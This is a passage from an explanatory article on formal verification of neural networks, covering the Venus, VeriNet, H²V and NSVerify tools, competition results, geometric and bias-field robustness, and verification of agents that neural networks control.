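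Venus looks for dependencies during the search, because each node that the solver fixes tightens the bounds on later nodes and can reveal new dependencies. Running this analysis at every opportunity slows the tool down. On MNIST, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis at roughly one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

Venus can also split an input's range in half and verify each half separately. This makes more nodes stable, but it suits networks with few inputs, because the number of cases can double with each additional input split.

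### How Venus compared in 2020

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify, which represented the plain MILP approach, and with two leading verifiers from other groups, Neurify and Marabou. They used three sets of problems:

- *MNIST*, images of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 512 nodes, and the specification was local robustness with a distance of 0.05.
- *CIFAR-10*, small colour photographs. The network had hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 nodes, and the distance was 0.01.
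- *ACAS Xu*, 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 nodes and only five inputs.

| Problems solved | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (of 100) | 100 | 95 | 65 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (of 100) | 100 | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (of 172) | 170 | 6 | 167 | 156 |

Venus was the only tool that did well on all three problem sets, but some of the other tools' low scores probably exaggerate its lead. Each problem had a limit of one hour and each set a limit of 24 hours. Marabou ran for exactly 24 hours on each image set, as did NSVerify on ACAS Xu, so they may never have reached most of the problems in those sets. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 of the MNIST problems. But it was the fastest tool at finding counterexamples, and it took less than half as long as Venus on the ACAS Xu problems that Venus, Neurify and Marabou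 all solved.

Dependency analysis explains only part of the result. For ACAS Xu it was switched off, so the high score there owed nothing to it. On MNIST, Botoeva and colleagues also ran Venus with different combinations of its techniques:

| Techniques used on MNIST | Problems solved | Average time on problems solved by every version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic MILP encoding | 98 | 38 seconds |
| With dependency analysis | 98 | 26 seconds |
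| With tighter linear constraints from earlier work | 100 | 36 seconds |
| All techniques | 100 | 27 seconds |

Dependency analysis cut the average time by about a third, while the tighter constraints made it possible to solve the last two problems.

Verification on MNIST was hardest at distances between 0.05 and 0.07. At smaller distances the bounds are tight and proofs are easier, while at larger ones the network often has counterexamples that are easy to find.

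In 2021 Kouvaros and Lomuscio extended the idea with dependency-based branching, which uses dependencies between nodes to choose which one to split on. Fixing a node that many others depend on can fix several of them at once.

### VeriNet and symbolic bounds

The lab's other main verifier, VeriNet, first bounds the network's output and splits nodes only when the bounds are too loose. It computes the bounds by symbolic interval propagation, which passes linear functions of the inputs through the layers.

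Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and suppose the specification says that

y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

never exceeds 2.5. Bounding the two terms separately gives only y ≤ 4, because it ignores the fact that they share their inputs and cannot both reach 2 together.

Symbolic propagation keeps track of this. When z lies between −2 and 2, max(z, 0) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1. Using that line for both terms gives

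y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This is still too loose, because y never actually exceeds 2.

The next step is to split the first node. If the first node is inactive, only the second term remains and y ≤ 2. If the first node is active, the bound is still 3, so the second node needs splitting as well. With both active, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With only the first active, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. These three cases prove the specification.

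VeriNet also searches for adversarial inputs, which are counterexamples close to the original input. When the bounds fail to prove a case, VeriNet can use them to find an input that might violate the specification. It then changes this input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds a real counterexample, it can stop without examining the remaining cases.

The order in which a verifier splits nodes can greatly affect the number of cases. An obvious choice is the node whose straight-line approximation adds most to the error in the output bound. DeepSplit, which Henriksen and Lomuscio published in 2021, also estimates the indirect effect of a split. Tighter bounds on an early node tighten the approximations of later nodes and may make some of those nodes stable, so a node with little direct influence on the output can be a good one to split.

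Computing the bounds takes a lot of computation in large networks. Back-substitution, the most precise version of symbolic propagation, starts with an expression for a late layer and rewrites it one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to shorten this process. Partway back through the network, the method uses easier-to-compute bounds it already has to check whether a node must be stable. If so, it stops rewriting that node's expression. The final bounds are as tight as those from full back-substitution.

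How much time the method saves depends on the network and on how much the input can change. For small changes in brightness, it cut the time for one pass by up to 39% on ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, and by up to 35% on ResNet34, which has 21.8 million. For larger changes, few nodes become stable early, and the checks can take more time than they save. On one smaller network, a pass took 18% longer.

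Kouvaros and colleagues also added the method to Venus, where it saved at most 27% on ResNet18. With the largest brightness change they tried, Venus timed out on all 50 ResNet18 problems with or without the method.

### The state of complete verification

VeriNet came third of 11 tools in the 2022 competition, according to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. Debona, which researchers at RWTH Aachen built on the 2020 version of VeriNet, came eighth.

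*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists seven entrants, none of them from Imperial, and no Imperial tool appeared in the 2025 or 2026 rankings. The lab still has some links to the competition. Safe Intelligence helped pay for the computing in 2026, and Elena Botoeva, the first author of the Venus paper, is now at the University of Kent, where she and Max Peeperkorn develop Bright, a verifier that came seventh of 13 tools in 2026.

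α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. Like VeriNet, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and it does much of the work on GPUs. For smaller networks it can also use a MILP encoding. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

Vibecheck finished second with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

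The 2020 comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Venus left two of 172 ACAS Xu problems unsolved with a limit of one hour per problem. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the competition's version with a limit of just under two minutes per problem, though on more powerful machines.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's specifications, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

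However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers (a newer type of image network) with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, though the organisers of that set had removed the easy problems.

Networks trained to be robust can be hard to verify too. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six image classifiers with a method that Lomuscio helped develop, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness problems for each. About 5% were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds, and 14% for one network.

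Competition results also measure speed better than they detect false proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than the overall winner. But the problems' designers had filtered out images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

Another set of problems tests for this by hiding counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only main-track penalty on these problems. A more general remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every verifier to produce a proof of its positive results. A separate program could then check the proof, so users would not have to trust the verifier.

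## Verifying image classifiers and agents controlled by neural networks

Local robustness usually allows each pixel to change independently by a small amount. In real use, many pixels change together, as when a cloud covers the sun and darkens most of a picture, or when a camera turns and everything in view moves. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, therefore defined robustness to *transformations*. A network is robust in this sense if it gives the same label to every version of a picture that a stated range of shifts, scalings or lighting changes can produce.

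Allowing a larger distance would not have the same effect. In one of their examples, brightening a handwritten digit changes pixels by up to 17.16, while adding random noise changes them by up to 16.02. Any distance large enough to include the brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy one, whose correct label is less clear.

### Brightness, shifts and scaling

Changing the contrast and brightness of a picture turns each pixel value x into μx + ν, with the same μ and ν for every pixel. Since the original picture is fixed, x is known and the new value is linear in μ and ν. Kouvaros and Lomuscio could therefore add the change to the MILP encoding as an extra layer in front of the network. If only the brightness ν varies, all 784 pixels of a digit change by the same amount, so the possible pictures form a line instead of a 784-dimensional box.

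For shifts and scaling, the encoding lists every option and gives each a 0-or-1 variable, exactly one of which must be 1. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction give nine options. The 2018 encoding does not cover rotation.

Running the network on nine pictures would be enough to check nine shifts. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which blend neighbouring pixels, are harder to check. Encoding the blending exactly required too many yes-or-no variables, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio let every pixel vary by a further amount ρ. If ρ is large enough, the resulting set contains all the blended pictures, and a proof for the set covers them. But the set also contains pictures that no shift could produce, so a counterexample may result more from the added noise than from the shift.

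They tested a network with 1,481 nodes that classified 93% of MNIST digits correctly. They chose 100 digits that it got right and gave the solver 200 seconds for each. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the solver reached an answer for 90 digits and found none of them robust. At most seven digits were robust to any range of scaling, and at most two to any range of lighting.

These results probably make the network look worse than it was. The mildest lighting test apparently raised the brightness by 0.01 to 0.03 and changed the contrast by at most 1%, yet 98 of the 100 digits failed. Such slight changes probably would not have caused so many failures without the added noise.

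Some of the counts also conflict. A digit that is robust when shrunk by any factor from 2 to 9 must be robust for factors of 2 and 3. But Kouvaros and Lomuscio report seven robust digits for the wider range and none for the narrower one, where the solver reached an answer for 97 of the 100 digits.

The counterexamples were still somewhat useful for training. A network trained on ordinary digits classified 19% of transformed digits correctly. Retraining it with more than 10,000 transformed digits from the verifier raised this to 26%.

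### Bias fields

The lab worked with Daniel Rueckert, a medical imaging researcher, on *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), which presents a way to verify whether image classifiers are robust to bias fields. A *bias field* describes smooth variation in brightness across an image, which can be caused by the slightly uneven magnetic field of a magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner or by uneven lighting in a photograph.

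Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, set out the definition. One smooth function multiplies each pixel and another is added to it. Both have the form

B(u, v) = Σ aₜ₉ uᵗ v^g, with t and g each running from 0 to 3,

where u and v give the pixel's position as a fraction of the picture's height and width. (The subscript on a stands for the pair t, g.) In a single row, for example, the multiplier 1 + 0.5v leaves the first pixel alone, brightens the middle one by a quarter and brightens the last one by half.

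Each function has 16 coefficients, so 32 numbers describe the whole change. For a fixed picture, every new pixel value is linear in these numbers, so the verifier can add a layer in front of the classifier and treat the result as a network with 32 inputs instead of the 150,528 needed for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

Symbolic bounds become expressions in 32 variables that capture how the pixels change together. Having so few inputs also makes it more practical to split their ranges, as Venus can.

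The lab built both into VeriNetBF, a version of VeriNet that also runs on GPUs. It could analyse classifiers with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU nodes, trained on CIFAR-10, the larger photograph collection ImageNet, and New York University's fastMRI scans. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 Venus tests had 2,048 nodes. Much of this increase comes from checking a far smaller set of pictures, so the results don't show that VeriNetBF could handle independent pixel changes in networks of that size.

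The advantage also depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that plain interval bounds remove it completely when the brightness of every pixel changes by the same amount, up to λ, because the bounds are exactly as loose as if each pixel could change independently by up to λ. They therefore trained networks with symbolic bounds, which gave better accuracy and up to 31% higher certified robustness to bias fields than training with interval bounds.

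### Rotation and camera movement

Rotation is harder to encode because a pixel's value is not linear in the angle. As a picture turns, a pixel may go from black to white to grey. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel's value above and below with straight-line segments for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. A verifier can then pass these bounds through the network.

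To find a lower bound, the method calculates the pixel's value at several angles and fits a line below those samples. Between samples, the pixel's value could still fall below the line. The method corrects for this using a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose the line touches the pixel's value at two samples one degree apart, and the gap between the line and the value can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Halfway between the samples, the value can be at most 0.05 below the line, so lowering the line by 0.05 makes the bound correct at every angle in between.

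In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended this to a camera that moves or turns in three dimensions. The work came from Safe Intelligence and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation. When a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a formula called a *homography* gives the point in the first picture that corresponds to each point in the second. Unlike the formula for rotating a flat picture, it divides by a quantity that represents depth, which makes distant things look smaller. If this denominator reaches zero, a pixel's value can jump and no Lipschitz constant exists, so the calculation has to account for it.

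Durand and colleagues report that they sped up the earlier method by up to 89% and tightened its bounds by 7%. They adapted Venus to use the new bounds and found that camera movement exposed weaknesses in some networks from the verification competition and in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible.

A successful check is a proof for every camera position in the range, but only under the model's assumptions. The scene must be mostly flat, nothing may block the view as the camera moves, and the lens distortion must be known. A runway fits these assumptions better than the buildings beside it. If the camera only rotates, the formula also holds for scenes that are not flat.

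### H²V and larger networks

The methods so far compute bounds through the layers of the network, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, which instead searches the transformation's parameters for the smallest *margin*, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the smallest margin is above zero, the network is robust.

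A combination of rotation and scaling has two parameters, so its possible values fill a square. H²V covers this square with a Hilbert curve, an endlessly folded line that passes through every point. A single number t between 0 and 1 therefore specifies both parameters. The same construction works for more than two parameters.

Moving a little along the curve can move the parameters quite far, so an ordinary Lipschitz constant no longer works. The margin m instead satisfies a *Hölder* condition, which for two parameters is

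|m(t) − m(s)| ≤ H·√|t − s|.

Suppose H = 4 and the margin is 3 at both t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. Every point between 0 and 1 is within 0.25 of a sample, so the margin cannot fall below 3 − 4 × √0.25 = 1, and two runs of the network are enough to verify infinitely many transformations. With more parameters, the square root becomes a higher root, which loosens the bounds and requires more samples.

The method's weak point is that it has to estimate H. The lower bound is sound only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant. If the estimate is too small, the search can settle on a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere. In this example, if the true constant were 8, the margin could fall to −1 and the network might not be robust.

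Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and use heuristics to reduce the risk of errors when those conditions do not hold. They found no incorrect results on a large set of problems from the verification competition and SoundnessBench, a collection with hidden counterexamples. This is good evidence that the tool is reliable, but outside those conditions a positive answer comes from a careful search and is not a proof. It also has no stated probability of error, so it is not a statistical guarantee.

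In exchange, H²V handles much larger models than the exact verifiers. The tests covered image classifiers from ResNet34 to ResNet152, vision transformers, and networks that classify long video clips. ResNet152 has about 60 million parameters, so Safe Intelligence's figure of 300 million presumably refers to a vision transformer.

Lomuscio also lists object detectors among his current subjects. A detector labels each object and draws a box around it, so a specification has to limit how far the box may move.

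### Uncertain weights and suggested changes

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. Drawing a value for every weight gives an ordinary network. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a network drawn this way is robust around a particular input.

For example, a network might have one weight w, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and answer "yes" when wx ≥ 0.45. It answers "yes" for every input x between 0.9 and 1.1 exactly when w is at least 0.5, so the true probability of a robust "yes" is 0.5. A verifier that proves robustness for all w between 0.6 and 0.8 has shown that this probability is at least 0.2. Proving it for w between 0.8 and 1 as well raises the lower bound to 0.4.

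Real networks have many weights, so the verifier looks for boxes of weights that do not overlap, proves that every network in each box is robust, and adds up the boxes' probabilities. The sum is a proven lower bound on the probability that the network is robust. The weights are now unknowns that multiply one another from layer to layer, which a MILP cannot express directly. The lab's method expands each box step by step as long as the proof succeeds, because larger boxes contain more probability and give a tighter bound.

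The lab has also used verification to check explanations. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. Suppose the lender's model approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least £20,000, and the applicant earns £25,000 and owes £10,000. Raising their income to £30,000 would be just enough, but they would still be refused if they reached only £29,900. If the lender suggests £32,000 instead, the applicant would be approved even if their income were up to £1,000 lower than planned and their debt up to £1,000 higher.

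With a neural network, nobody can use a simple formula to tell whether every input near the *suggested* one also gets the new decision. A verifier can check this by proving local robustness around the suggested input.

### Controllers in a closed loop

A neural network that controls an agent works in a *closed loop*. It reads the state of the environment and chooses an action, which changes the environment, and then it reads the new state. Because each action affects the states that follow, checking single decisions can miss a fault that builds up over several rounds.

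In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) built NSVerify to check a fixed number of steps at once. It copies the constraints that describe the network and the environment for each step, and sets the state at the end of each copy equal to the state at the start of the next. It then adds constraints for the allowed starting states and the forbidden final ones to form a single MILP. Any solution is a complete run that ends in a forbidden state.

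Their main test was a controller that keeps a pendulum upright by applying a turning force 20 times a second. The pendulum starts between 0 and 2.8 degrees to the right and may be swinging further right. Among other things, they checked whether it could still be leaning at least 2.6 degrees to the right after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Yes-or-no variables (approximate) | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
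| 2 | 492 | 0.26 seconds |
| 4 | 984 | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1,476 | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 1,968 | 77 seconds |

The MILP grows steadily with the number of steps, but each extra step multiplies the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. The eight-step problem, which covers only 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's movement, was twice the size of the four-step problem and took 50 times as long to solve.

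In a one-step test, NSVerify also found a state in which the pendulum was falling to the left and the controller pushed it slightly further left. The mirror-image test on the right found no such fault, so the controller had not learned to treat the two sides alike. The reported starting angle is outside the range stated for the test, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

These answers apply to an approximation of the pendulum. The real pendulum's motion depends on the sine of its angle, which linear constraints cannot express exactly, so Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to approximate the nonlinear parts of the equations. They suggest measuring the error by its average over sample points, but the error at a particular point can be large even when the average is small, and errors can build up over many steps. To carry a proof over to the true equations, engineers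 would need to bound the largest error and include that bound in the constraints.

### Memory, chance and other agents

The pendulum controller in those tests reacted only to the current state. A recurrent network's output also depends on earlier states, because part of its output feeds back into the next step. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) handles this by *unrolling* the network. For a history of three observations, the tool RNSVerify replaces the loop with three layers, each taking one observation and the information carried over from the previous layer. The result is an ordinary network that gives exactly the same output for histories of that length.

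The method of unrolling greatly affects the running time. One method processes all the observations in the first layer and carries the results forward, while the other passes each observation along unchanged until the network needs it. In one eight-step test on the pendulum, the first took 693 seconds and the second 0.7 seconds. The second needed 4,970 variables, compared with 11,130 for the first.

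Checking more steps does not always take longer, because a solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample. With the second version, the same question took 32 seconds at seven steps, probably because the specification was true there and the solver had to rule out every run. At three steps, the solver took about an eighth of a second to show that a stricter version of the specification was false. In the counterexample, the pendulum started upright and motionless, and the controller pushed left three times in a row and let it fall.

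In both tools each action has one possible outcome, but a gust of wind or another driver can make the same action lead to different states. If every step has two possible outcomes, eight steps have 256 possible sequences of outcomes for each starting state. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020) that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system will ever reach a given state. Their tool, VenMAS, therefore checks specifications only up to a fixed number of steps, which is enough to find faults that appear early. According to Imperial College London's descriptions of the lab's software, a second version, also from 2020, checks systems of several agents that each perceive their surroundings through a neural network.

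Checking a limited number of steps cannot prove requirements such as "the pendulum never falls". NSVerify's theory includes one way to prove them. If allowing one more step adds no new reachable states, the set of reachable states is complete, as in model checking. But the states here are made up of real numbers, so the set may keep growing forever.

Hosseini and Lomuscio later addressed this problem in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, which gives a sound algorithm for verifying recurrent agents with no limit on the number of steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, extends verification to systems of several agents that have memory and see only part of their environment. Specifications can use all of linear temporal logic, including requirements on endless runs, such as that whenever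 its battery is low, a robot eventually recharges.
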